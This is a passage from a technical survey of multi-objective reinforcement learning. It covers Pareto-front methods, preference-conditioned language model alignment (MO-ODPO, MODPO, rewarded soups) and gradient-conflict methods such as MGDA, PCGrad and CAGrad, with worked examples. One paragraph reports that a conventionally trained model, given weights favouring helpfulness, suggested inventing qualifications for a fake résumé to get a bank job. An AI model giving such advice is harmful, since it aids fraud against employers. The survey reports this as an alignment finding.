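The curve is S-shaped because the algorithm assumes that more weight brings more improvement, up to a limit. It estimates $A$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the training records of policies with similar scores. It then adds each predicted result to the current front and picks the pairs of policy and weight vector that would improve the front most. A better front has a larger hypervolume (the volume of objective space that the front dominates, measured from a reference point) and smaller gaps between neighbouring points. The algorithm trains each chosen policy with its paired weight vector, updates the front and repeats.

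Suppose the front consists of (8, 1) and (1, 8) and the reference point is (0, 0), so the hypervolume is 15. One candidate run is expected to produce a policy at (9, 1) and another a policy at (4, 5). The first would raise the hypervolume to 16 and the second to 27, so PGMORL chooses the second run.

Xu and colleagues compared PGMORL with five other methods on seven simulated robot tasks, four of which traded forward speed against energy efficiency. PGMORL found the densest front on every task and the largest hypervolume on five. On the other two, an older evolutionary method called MOEA/D beat it on hypervolume by less than 1%. PGMORL's clearest win over MOEA/D was on a two-legged walker, with a hypervolume of 4.82 million against 4.44 million. It still missed one corner of the front on that task, because policies heading there went through a long stretch without progress, and PGMORL gives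 such policies low priority when it forecasts improvement from recent gains.

### Tracking the front from its ends

*Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (Zhao, Che and colleagues, 2026) traces the Pareto front without a population of policies to choose from. The algorithm first trains one policy for each objective alone. If the objectives are speed and energy efficiency, for example, it starts from the fastest policy and makes a few updates that raise efficiency but lower speed, then a larger number that raise both. It saves the result and repeats these steps to move the policy along the front. It then finds the largest gap in the front, trains a new policy aimed at that gap and repeats the same steps from there. Finally, it pools the saved policies and discards the dominated ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that the repeated updates converge exponentially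 fast to a neighbourhood of the Pareto stationary policies, but their evidence that the method covers the whole front is experimental.

They tested tracking on six simulated robot tasks against PGMORL and two later evolutionary methods, with five runs each. When every method used PPO, the average results were:

| Task | Hypervolume, tracking | Hypervolume, best rival | Steps, tracking | Steps, best rival |
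|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-2 | 1.37 × 10⁷ | 1.31 × 10⁷ | 17.6 million | 41.9 million |
| HalfCheetah-2 | 3.10 × 10⁶ | 3.09 × 10⁶ | 13.5 million | 41.9 million |
| Hopper-2 | 3.37 × 10⁷ | 3.18 × 10⁷ | 27.0 million | 85.2 million |
| Ant-2 | 0.43 × 10⁶ | 0.94 × 10⁶ | 24.6 million | 85.2 million |
| Swimmer-2 | 3.49 × 10⁶ | 3.52 × 10⁶ | 5.5 million | 21.0 million |
| Hopper-3 | 7.58 × 10¹⁰ | 7.62 × 10¹⁰ | 55.7 million | 135.2 million |

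With PPO, tracking used about a third as many steps as its rivals but was ahead on only three tasks, and on Ant-2 it scored less than half as much as the best rival. The better headline results come from a version that replaces PPO with TD7, an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience. On Walker2d-2, that version reached a hypervolume of 2.04 × 10⁷ in 11.2 million steps. It used 78% fewer steps than the rivals on average (the paper's introduction presents this average as a maximum). But the rivals kept PPO, so much of the gain in score probably comes from the learning algorithm. On Ant-2, swapping PPO for another algorithm that reuses experience raised tracking's hypervolume from 0.43 million to 3.75 million. The reduction in steps is easier to attribute to tracking, although it depends on how many steps the researchers judged sufficient for each method to converge.

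Zhao and colleagues also tried tasks with four, six and nine objectives, this time tracking from a single starting policy. On the nine-objective task, tracking reached a hypervolume of 8.22 × 10³¹ in 630,000 steps, while the best competing method reached 7.93 × 10³¹ in 2.5 million. According to their analysis, computing time grows only linearly with the number of objectives. Growth stays linear because the method follows a few paths instead of filling a grid. But with nine objectives the front can be an eight-dimensional surface, and a few paths will leave most of it unexplored.

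### A continuous curve of policies

Pirotta, Parisi and Restelli (2014), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material*, optimise a whole curve of policies at once. A function $\phi_\rho$ turns a position $t$ on the curve into policy parameters, and gradient steps on $\rho$ improve

$$L(\rho)=\int I\big(\mathbf{J}(\phi_\rho(t))\big)\,dV,$$

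where $I$ scores a point in objective space and $dV$ is a small piece of the curve's length there (or of its area, with three objectives).

In the earlier model, which gives reply A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise B, let $\theta=\rho_1+\rho_2t$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. With $\rho_1=-3$ and $\rho_2=6$, the expected scores run from (0.5, 9.5) to (9.5, 0.5), so the two parameters $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are enough to describe nearly the whole front.

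Choosing $I$ is difficult. If it measures distance from the ideal point (10, 10), minimising the total shrinks $\rho_2$ to zero, because the total adds up over the length of the curve and is smallest when the curve has no length. Pirotta and colleagues saw this collapse on a small control problem with two objectives. When they instead maximised distance from a bad reference point, the curve kept growing and its policies became dominated. A third scoring function worked, and so did one of the functions that had failed, once the curve was forced to pass through the two extreme solutions. The method also takes more computation because the gradient involves second derivatives of the returns, which the algorithm has to estimate from noisy runs.

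### One policy that takes the weights as input

A network can also learn the relation between weights and behaviour itself. The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,w)$, and training maximises an average over randomly drawn weights:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim D}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,J_i\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,w)\big)\Big].$$

In each round, the algorithm draws a weight vector, runs the policy with that vector attached to its observations, and updates the policy to increase the sum of the objectives under those weights. *AMOR* (2025) trains a character controller this way with a multi-objective version of PPO. *PCHC* (2026) applies preference conditioning to humanoid robots, in simulation and on real hardware.

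With a flexible enough network and perfect training, the policy would maximise the weighted sum for almost every $w$. Even then, changing the weights would shift the trade-off smoothly only if something like a KL penalty made the flat faces of the Pareto front curved.

Training can also produce a policy that ignores the weights it is given as input. With replies A and B and weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, such a policy averages a weighted score of 5, while one that responds perfectly to the weights averages 7.5. If training only draws weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the perfect policy's average falls to 5.5, so there is little to gain from using the weights.

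Xu and colleagues doubt that one continuous family of policies can serve every preference. They found that the best policies for their two-legged walker fell into four separate clusters in parameter space, and they report that policies from different clusters moved differently. A "meta-policy", which starts from shared parameters and adapts to each weight vector in a few training iterations, reached a hypervolume of 2.10 million, against PGMORL's 4.82 million. This evidence doesn't directly test a network that receives the weights as input, which could in principle store several gaits and switch between them, though it would still have to learn where to switch.

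### Conditioning a language model

Because language models take text as input, the developer can write the weights into the prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MO-ODPO that does this. Each training step draws weights, rounds them to one decimal place and puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's prompt. The current model then writes two replies. Reward models score both replies without the weights in their input, and the algorithm computes the weighted sum of each reply's scores. A DPO update then makes the reply with the higher total more likely relative to the other.

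Suppose one reply scores (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.4, 0.8). With weights of (0.8, 0.2), their totals are 0.76 and 0.48, so the first reply is preferred. With weights of (0.2, 0.8), the totals are 0.34 and 0.72, so the second is preferred. The model learns to use the prefixes because the preferred reply in the same pair can change with the prefix.

Other methods put the preference elsewhere:

- MODPO, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, fixes the weights inside the loss. The resulting model takes no weights as input, so each new trade-off needs another training run.
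- Rewards-in-Context, by Yang and colleagues (2024), puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights. The model learns by imitating replies labelled with their scores, then by generating new ones and imitating the best. A target may be out of reach, as (9, 9) is in the three-reply example, so the developer needs a rule for turning preferences into attainable targets.
- Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues (2024), puts the weights into the network's parameters. It adds a small trainable matrix product $U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma,s\,w)\,V^\top$ to the original parameter matrices, so a new preference $w$ changes a few diagonal entries.
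- HyperDPO, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, uses a small network to turn the weights into a mask over trainable vectors placed before the prompt. Training minimises $\mathbb{E}_{w}[\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i]$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the DPO loss for objective $i$.

MODPO's loss follows from the DPO derivation. At the optimum, the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the total reward $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$, up to a term that cancels between replies to the same prompt. Solving for $r_1$ and inserting it into the Bradley–Terry formula for helpfulness comparisons gives

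$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_1}\big(\Delta-w_2\,[r_2(y_w)-r_2(y_l)]\big)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two replies' log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO. Suppose the weights are equal and the more helpful reply scores 2 points lower on safety. At the start of training $\Delta=0$, and the gradient pushes $\Delta$ upwards with strength 0.24, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the more helpful reply is 2 points safer, the strength is 1.76. The model thus learns less from comparisons in which helpfulness comes at the expense of safety.

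Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested COS-DPO, the later version of HyperDPO, on PKU-SafeRLHF with Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. One conditioned model reached a hypervolume of 0.1689, compared with 0.1687 for separately trained weighted-sum models and 0.1427 for merged specialists. The conditioned model took 2.4 hours to train in one run, the separate models took 26 hours over eleven runs, and the specialists took 4.8 hours over two, so training time was roughly proportional to the number of runs. However, the scores come from losses on held-out preference pairs, not from judgments of replies the models wrote, so the experiment is better evidence of faster training than of useful control over a chatbot.

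Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models, from 2023, on helpfulness and harmlessness data and on a summarisation dataset, then sampled replies at 11 settings of the weights. By reward-model scores, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context, ordinary Rewarded Soups (described below) and a policy given the weights in its prompt but trained with conventional reinforcement learning. It did not dominate a soup of specialists trained with online DPO, which reached the highest score on each reward separately. MO-ODPO also beat the other methods by 3 to 15% in comparisons judged by Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was not used in training.

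The weights drawn during training affected the range of trade-offs the model could produce. On the helpfulness data, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that was either helpful or harmless, with little in between. On summarisation, drawing mostly balanced weights kept the model near a single trade-off, regardless of which one was requested in the prompt.

The same weights can also produce different responses from different models. Two models were given weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness and asked how to use a fake identity to get a job in a bank. The MO-ODPO model warned against it and listed the risks, while the conventionally trained model suggested making up qualifications for a fake résumé. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them".

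### Averaging the parameters of specialists

Model merging allows the trade-off to be chosen after training. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) start with several copies of one model and train each on a different reward. They then take a weighted average of the copies' parameters, $\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i$, try several values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts and keep the one that best fits the user's preference. The method needs one training run per objective, regardless of how many trade-offs are tried.

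Averaged parameters need not give averaged behaviour. Imagine a tiny network whose output is the product of its two parameters. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both output 1, but their average, (0, 0), outputs 0. Rame and colleagues therefore state what they need as working hypotheses. One is that the merged model does at least as well on every objective as the average of the specialists' scores,

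$$J_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,J_k(\theta_i).$$

The second hypothesis is that the merged models trace out the Pareto front. The paper proves that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with curvature along the same axes. This condition is more plausible when the specialists share a pre-trained starting point and stay close to it. According to the paper, the first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

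The first hypothesis can fail even when the second holds. In the model that chooses A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, let the specialists have $\theta=3$ and $\theta=-3$, with scores of (9.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 9.5). Averaging their parameters 70/30 gives $\theta=1.2$ and scores of (7.7, 2.3), while averaging their scores 70/30 gives (6.8, 3.2). The merged model is Pareto optimal, but its safety score of 2.3 is below the 3.2 that the first hypothesis requires. It is therefore best to choose $\lambda$ by testing the merged models.

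Rame and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA-7B supported both hypotheses. When two reward models scored news summaries, the merged front lay above the straight line between the specialists. The researchers also compared the merged front with the front from a series of weighted-sum runs, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The merged front scored 0.367 on Reuters articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for the weighted-sum runs. Merging came close to the weighted-sum results with only two training runs.

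The robot results suggest that averaging may work poorly for specialists that have learned different strategies. Xu and colleagues interpolated between neighbouring policies in the same cluster with errors below 1% on most tasks, but found that the clusters themselves were disjoint. Gupta and colleagues point out that a specialist can perform very badly on a reward it never trained on, which worsens the intermediate trade-offs. Serving users with different preferences is also awkward, because each new weight vector needs its own merged parameters.

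### Combining outputs and distilling specialists

Instead of averaging parameters, a developer can run all the specialists and combine the probabilities they give to each reply. For specialists trained with the same KL penalty and reference model, there is an exact rule. Each specialist's optimum is $\pi_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, so

$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_iw_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

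which is the best policy for the weighted sum. In practice, models generate one token at a time, and applying the rule to each token separately only approximates the rule for whole replies. The cost is that every specialist has to run for every token.

Ren and colleagues use a similar identity to adjust the KL penalty after training. They take a weighted average of the reference model's and the trained model's log-probabilities, with weights $1-1/c$ and $1/c$, which gives the optimal policy for a penalty $c$ times as large. In the three-reply example with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, setting $c=4$ turns the policy for $\beta=0.5$, which scores (9.7, 0.2), into the policy for $\beta=2$, which scores (6.6, 3.0).

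Distillation avoids running several models by training a single student to copy the specialists. The student's policy depends on the training method. If it imitates replies sampled from the specialists in shares $\lambda_i$ and learns perfectly, its policy is the mixture $\sum_i\lambda_i\pi_i$, and its expected scores are the specialists' expected scores averaged with the same weights. If it instead trains on its own replies to minimise $\sum_iw_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)$, its optimal policy is given by the product rule above.

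For the three replies with $\beta=2$, a 70/30 mixture favouring the helpfulness specialist scores (6.8, 3.1), while the product rule with the same weights scores (8.0, 1.7). Imitating sampled replies therefore makes the shares predictable, but a student trained with fixed shares offers only one trade-off. To offer a range of trade-offs, the developer has to vary the shares during training and give them to the student as an input, but the student may not learn to use them. The choice of shares matters less when the specialists cover different prompts, such as mathematics and programming, because the student can copy each one on its own subject.

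## Update directions that improve every objective

A weighted sum fixes each objective's share of the update before training starts. Other methods recompute the shares at every step from the current gradients, looking for a *common improvement direction*, a parameter step that improves every objective to first order. These methods don't need preference weights, and most are based on the idea that an update should not worsen one objective when a step that improves all of them is available.

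### Conflict and stationarity

For objectives $J_1,\dots,J_k$ to maximise, with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$, a direction $d$ is a common improvement direction if $g_i\cdot d>0$ for every $i$. Two gradients conflict if their inner product is negative, which means they are more than 90 degrees apart. Conflicting gradients can still have a common improvement direction. If the angle between them is 170 degrees, the direction halfway between them is 85 degrees from each and improves both objectives. With two objectives, a common improvement direction exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

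The gradients $g_1=(4,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$ conflict because their inner product is −4. A step along their average, (1.5, 0.5), changes objective 1 at a rate of $4\times1.5=6$ per unit of step size and objective 2 at a rate of $-1.5+0.5=-1$. The average therefore harms objective 2, although the direction (1, 2) would improve both.

The harm occurs because the gradients conflict and $g_1$ is almost three times as long as $g_2$. If two gradients have the same length $\ell$ and an angle $\varphi$ between them, their average changes each objective at the rate $\tfrac12\ell^2(1+\cos\varphi)$, which is never negative.

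Parameters are Pareto stationary if no common improvement direction exists. An equivalent test is whether some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

$$\sum_i\lambda_i g_i=0\quad\text{for some }\lambda_i\ge0\text{ with }\sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

If such weights exist, then $\sum_i\lambda_i\,(g_i\cdot d)=0$ for every direction $d$, so the rates $g_i\cdot d$ cannot all be positive. The converse follows from the derivation of MGDA.

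### MGDA

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) takes the step with the best worst-case improvement. Jean-Antoine Désidéri gave it that name in 2012, and Fliege and Svaiter had published a closely related method in 2000. For maximisation, each step solves

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2.$$

The second term keeps the step from growing without limit. The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so $\min_i g_i\cdot d$ equals $\min_\lambda\big(\sum_i\lambda_ig_i\big)\cdot d$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The expression is concave in $d$ and linear in $\lambda$, which allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For fixed weights, the best $d$ is simply $\sum_i\lambda_ig_i$, with value $\tfrac12\|\sum_i\lambda_ig_i\|^2$. That leaves the dual problem

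$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\|\sum_i\lambda_ig_i\Big\|^2,\qquad d^*=\sum_i\lambda_i^*g_i.$$

MGDA therefore steps along the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, the set of all their weighted averages. Finding this vector is the dual problem, which has one unknown per objective, whereas the original problem has one per model parameter.

Every objective improves along $d^*$ at a rate of at least $\|d^*\|^2$. If some gradient had $g_i\cdot d^*<\|d^*\|^2$, moving from $d^*$ slightly towards $g_i$ would give a shorter vector in the hull, but $d^*$ is the shortest. The average of these rates, weighted by $\lambda^*$, is $d^*\cdot d^*=\|d^*\|^2$. Since no rate is below this average, every objective with positive weight improves at exactly this rate. Objectives with zero weight may improve faster. If $d^*$ is zero, the parameters are Pareto stationary; otherwise, $d^*$ is a common improvement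 direction.

For two objectives the first weight has a closed form,

$$\lambda_1=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. In the example, $g_2-g_1=(-5,1)$, so $\lambda_1=6/26\approx0.23$ and $\lambda_2\approx0.77$. The step is about (0.15, 0.77), and it improves both objectives at a rate of 0.62. For a step of fixed length, no other direction does more for whichever objective gains less.

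### PCGrad and CAGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, propose a simpler repair called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2,\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_2\cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1.$$

It then adds the results. Gradients that do not conflict stay as they are. In the example, $g_1'=(4,0)+2(-1,1)=(2,2)$ and $g_2'=(-1,1)+\tfrac14(4,0)=(0,1)$, so the summed step is $(2,3)$.

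PCGrad's step can harm an objective to first order when there are three objectives, though never when there are only two. The algorithm projects each gradient against the others one at a time in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. For example, suppose the gradients are $g_1=(100,0,0)$, $g_2=(-1,2,0)$ and $g_3=(-1,-1,2)$. They are linearly independent, so some direction improves all three objectives, but PCGrad's step harms objective 2 or objective 3 regardless of the projection order.

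Yu and colleagues argue that PCGrad speeds up optimisation. In their account, conflict between gradients does little damage unless one gradient is also much longer than the other and the objectives curve sharply. A step then improves the dominant objective less, and worsens the other more, than the gradients predict. They prove that for two convex losses and step sizes of at most $1/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the total loss can change, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. It stalls at such a point even if one gradient is longer and the total loss could still be reduced.

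A second theorem gives conditions under which a single PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as an ordinary gradient step. The conditions include strong conflict, sharp curvature and a step size of at least $2/L$. No step size meets the conditions of both theorems, and ordinary gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower the loss with steps as long as the second theorem requires. The second theorem's curvature condition cannot hold for the gradients in the running example, whatever the shape of the objectives.

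*Conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad) keeps the update near the average gradient $g_0$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, choose the best worst-case step inside a ball around that average:

$$\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives the ordinary average, and very large values of $c$ give MGDA's direction. Like MGDA, CAGrad solves a dual problem with one unknown per objective. In the example, objective 2 is the worse off throughout, so CAGrad starts from (1.5, 0.5) and moves in the direction of $g_2$ to the edge of the ball. With $c=0.4$, the step still slightly harms objective 2, but the harm disappears once $c$ reaches about 0.45.

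| Method | Step | Rate for objective 1 | Rate for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | (1.50, 0.50) | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| PCGrad, summed | (2.00, 3.00) | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.4$ | (1.05, 0.95) | 4.21 | −0.11 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 |

The steps have different lengths, so the signs and the ratio within each row matter more than the sizes.

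CAGrad's guarantee depends on $c$. For $c<1$ and smooth losses, Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss, with an error bound $1/(1-c^2)$ times the bound for $c=0$. CAGrad then has the same target as an equally weighted sum but takes different steps toward it. For $c\ge1$, they prove only that any point where the algorithm stops is Pareto stationary. They also note that $g_0$ can be the gradient of another user-specified objective, so a developer could use unequal weights.

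This target requires CAGrad to harm an objective sometimes. If training reaches a Pareto optimal point that isn't the best point for the average, the only way to raise the average is to make some objective worse. An algorithm that refuses every such step, as MGDA does, has to stop there. (GAPO and RACO, two methods for language models, build on MGDA and CAGrad, while CoMOGA adds constraints to the search for a direction.)

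### Where MGDA stops

In the earlier model that gives reply A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise B, the helpfulness and safety gradients point in exactly opposite directions at every $\theta$. Every policy is therefore Pareto stationary, and MGDA leaves the probability of A at its starting value, whether that is 95% or 30%. PCGrad also leaves it unchanged.

Larger problems leave some room for improvement before training stops, but the endpoint still depends on the starting point. Liu and colleagues ran several methods from five starting points on a two-parameter toy problem. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck in two of the five runs. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto front, but where they reached it varied with the starting point. When classifying two overlapping images, MGDA ended up favouring one image and PCGrad the other.

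This behaviour is an advantage when the front is non-convex. *PSMGD* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on a standard test problem with such a front, using ten random starts for each. Weighted sums with random weights reached only two points, each of which neglected one objective, while MGDA found trade-offs in between. But which trade-offs it found depended on the random starting points rather than on a user's choice.

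MGDA also favours objectives with small gradients. If two gradients are at right angles, the closed form gives each a weight inversely proportional to its squared length. With lengths of 10 and 1, the longer gradient gets a weight of about 0.01, and both objectives improve at a rate of about 0.99, although following the longer gradient alone would improve its objective at a rate of 100. Li and colleagues, whose method matches a few models to many objectives, note that a small gradient often belongs to an objective that is already well optimised. That objective then controls the update. An objective at its maximum has a zero gradient, which stops MGDA altogether, however poor the others are. Li and colleagues' matching step counters this because it tends to give larger weights to objectives with low losses, which lengthens their gradients before MGDA compares them.

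A small gradient does not always mean that the objective is nearly solved. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per reply, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 1% each for A and B and 98% for C. Its expected scores are (4.02, 4.02), well below the (5, 5) that the even mixture of A and B achieves. But a softmax policy that puts almost all its probability on one reply has tiny gradients, and MGDA's step here has a squared length of about 0.0006. Researchers usually measure progress towards Pareto stationarity by this squared length, so with a tolerance of 0.001 they would count this dominated policy as converged.

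Gradient ascent on a weighted sum of the objectives stops when the weighted gradients add up to zero, which is the definition of Pareto stationarity. A proof that MGDA or a variant converges to a Pareto stationary point therefore does not show that it ends anywhere better than a weighted sum would. Unlike a weighted sum, MGDA does guarantee that no objective gets worse along the way, provided the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough.

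### Adding a preference

Ye and Liu let the user supply an extra criterion $F$, such as closeness to a chosen balance of scores. Stated for maximisation, their method, Pareto navigation gradient descent, takes the step closest to $\nabla F$ that still improves every objective at a required rate:

$$\min_v\ \tfrac12\|\nabla F-v\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i\cdot v\ge\phi\ \text{ for every } i.$$

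The required rate $\phi$ is proportional to $\|d^*\|^2$. Once $\|d^*\|^2$ falls below a small tolerance, the method drops the requirement and optimises $F$ alone. In the running example, suppose a user mainly wants objective 1, with $\nabla F=(4,0)$, and $\phi$ is half of MGDA's rate, or 0.31. The step is then (1.85, 2.15), which improves objective 1 at a rate of 7.4 and objective 2 at 0.31.

Their proof, for an idealised version with infinitely small steps, shows that the parameters become stationary to within any tolerance larger than the chosen one in finite time. From then on, they are always at least as good on every objective as some nearly stationary point. The method can therefore worsen one objective near the front, which it must do to reach the trade-off that is best under $F$.

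PMGDA treats the preference as a constraint instead. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *PMGDA*, express the preference as a function $h(\theta)$ that equals zero when the user is satisfied, for instance when the losses stand in a chosen ratio or lie inside a chosen region. If $h=0$, the algorithm takes a "prediction" step, which is MGDA restricted to directions that leave $h$ unchanged to first order. The dual is again a shortest-vector problem:

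$$\min_{\mu,\nu}\ \Big\|\sum_i\mu_ig_i+\nu\nabla h\Big\|,$$

where the $\mu_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1 and $\nu$ can be any number. If $h$ isn't zero, the algorithm takes a "correction" step, which reduces $h$ at a guaranteed rate while doing as little damage as possible to the objectives.

Suppose that $\nabla h=(2,-1)$ in the example. The prediction step must then lie along (1, 2). It is (0.2, 0.4), which improves the objectives at rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Objective 2 therefore loses about two-thirds of the improvement it would get under MGDA. If $\nabla h=(1,5)$ instead, the only directions that leave $h$ unchanged are (5, −1) and its opposite, and each improves one objective while harming the other. The prediction step is therefore zero, although both objectives could still improve if the preference were relaxed.

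Zhang and colleagues claim convergence for PMGDA only when the correction step returns the parameters exactly to the surface $h=0$. The limit point is then Pareto stationary relative to that surface. An earlier method by Gebken and colleagues already covers this case. For neural networks, PMGDA uses an approximate correction built from the available gradients, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

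Tchebycheff weights are another way to steer, and Hairi and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples that their actor-critic version needs.

### Noisy gradients

Reinforcement learning estimates gradients from sampled runs, and the noise in these estimates can bias MGDA's update. Any fixed weighted sum of unbiased gradient estimates is also unbiased, but MGDA computes its weights from the same noisy estimates using a non-linear formula. Its average weights therefore generally differ from the weights it would compute from the true gradients.

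Suppose that sampling returns $g_1=(7,0)$ half the time and $(1,0)$ the other half, so its average is still $(4,0)$, while $g_2$ is always $(-1,1)$. MGDA gives objective 1 a weight of 0.14 when the sample is $(7,0)$ and 0.60 when it is $(1,0)$. The average weight is 0.37, compared with the correct 0.23. The average step improves objective 1 at a rate of 0.62, as before, but objective 2 at only 0.48. Taking more steps doesn't remove this error, because every step has the same bias.

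An earlier remedy, which Liu and Vicente studied in 2021, uses larger and larger batches of samples as training proceeds. In reinforcement learning that means running the policy more and more often for each update. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, keep the batch size fixed and smooth the gradients over time instead. Their method, MoCo, stores a running estimate $y_i$ for each objective. At every step it moves the estimate a little towards the new sample $\hat g_i$, adjusts the weights slightly and then updates the policy:

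$$y_i\leftarrow y_i+\beta(\hat g_i-y_i),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\Pi\big(\lambda-\gamma(Y^\top Y+\rho I)\lambda\big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha Y\lambda.$$

Here $Y$ has the vectors $y_i$ as its columns, and $\Pi$ maps the weights back to non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The small constant $\rho$ makes the best weights unique. If the two samples of $g_1$ alternated and $\beta$ were 0.1, the running estimate would settle between (3.8, 0) and (4.2, 0), and the exact MGDA weight computed from this estimate would stay between 0.22 and 0.24. The smoothing works as long as the policy changes slowly enough for old samples to remain relevant.

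MoCo has three convergence theorems for smooth, non-convex objectives, all of which bound the squared length of the true MGDA step, averaged over $T$ updates. The most general bound shrinks as $T^{-1/12}$, so halving it takes 4,096 times as many updates. If the objective values stay bounded, the rate improves to $T^{-2/5}$. If the gradient estimates are also less biased, it improves to $T^{-1/2}$, and halving the bound takes four times as many updates. As the paper acknowledges, the theorems don't identify which Pareto stationary point the method will reach.

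On a toy problem with added noise, MoCo reached the Pareto front from every starting point, while PCGrad, CAGrad and the method of Liu and Vicente each failed to reach it from some. On ten simulated robot tasks, adding MoCo's smoothing to CAGrad raised the success rate from 83% to 86%. That difference is smaller than CAGrad's standard error of 4.5 points, so the toy problem is clearer evidence that the bias matters.

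Getting closer to the true MGDA direction can also slow convergence. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) tests MoDo on a strongly convex problem. Larger step sizes for the objective weights brought the updates closer to MGDA's direction but left the final parameters further from Pareto stationarity.

### Memory and time

A weighted sum needs one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) per update, because the algorithm can add the rewards or losses before computing the gradient. MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad need one backward pass for each objective, and a straightforward implementation stores all $k$ gradients at once. For a model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per number, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes. MoCo also has to keep its $k$ running estimates in memory between updates. Solving for the weights takes little computation by comparison when there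 are only a few objectives.

CAGrad has a faster version that computes separate gradients for only a random subset of the objectives and treats the rest as one group. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training ran twice as fast as PCGrad when they sampled 4 of 10 robot tasks, and five times as fast when they sampled 8 of 50. Success rates were one or two percentage points below full CAGrad's. The convergence guarantee for $c<1$ still holds because the step stays inside the same ball around the average.

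PSMGD saves time by solving MGDA's dual problem only once every $R$ steps. It blends the new weights with the previous ones and trains on the weighted sum of the objectives until it solves the problem again. With $k$ objectives, $R$ steps take $k+R-1$ backward passes instead of $kR$, or 19 instead of 100 when $k=R=10$. Xu, Ju and colleagues based the idea on their observation that MGDA's weights usually stabilize quickly.

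Their timings come from supervised learning. On a dataset with 11 molecular properties to predict, MGDA took 7.6 times as long per pass through the data as a weighted sum, PCGrad 3.6 times, CAGrad 3.1 times and PSMGD 1.3 times. On an image dataset with three tasks, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad took about two and a half times as long as a weighted sum, and PSMGD took 1.4 times as long. PSMGD also had better average results than MGDA on both datasets, so reusing old weights did not visibly hurt performance.

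For smooth, non-convex objectives, PSMGD's error bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, assuming bounded gradients, noise and objective values. The error is the squared norm of the gradient of the current weighted sum of objectives. The proof also requires newly computed weights to have less and less influence as training goes on, so the algorithm comes to resemble gradient descent on a weighted sum with nearly fixed weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that each step improves every objective, and a step with outdated weights may not.

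### Guarantees for policy gradients

Actor-critic methods add another source of error to policy gradients, because the critic may be unable to represent the true returns. More samples reduce the noise in the gradient estimates but do not remove this error.

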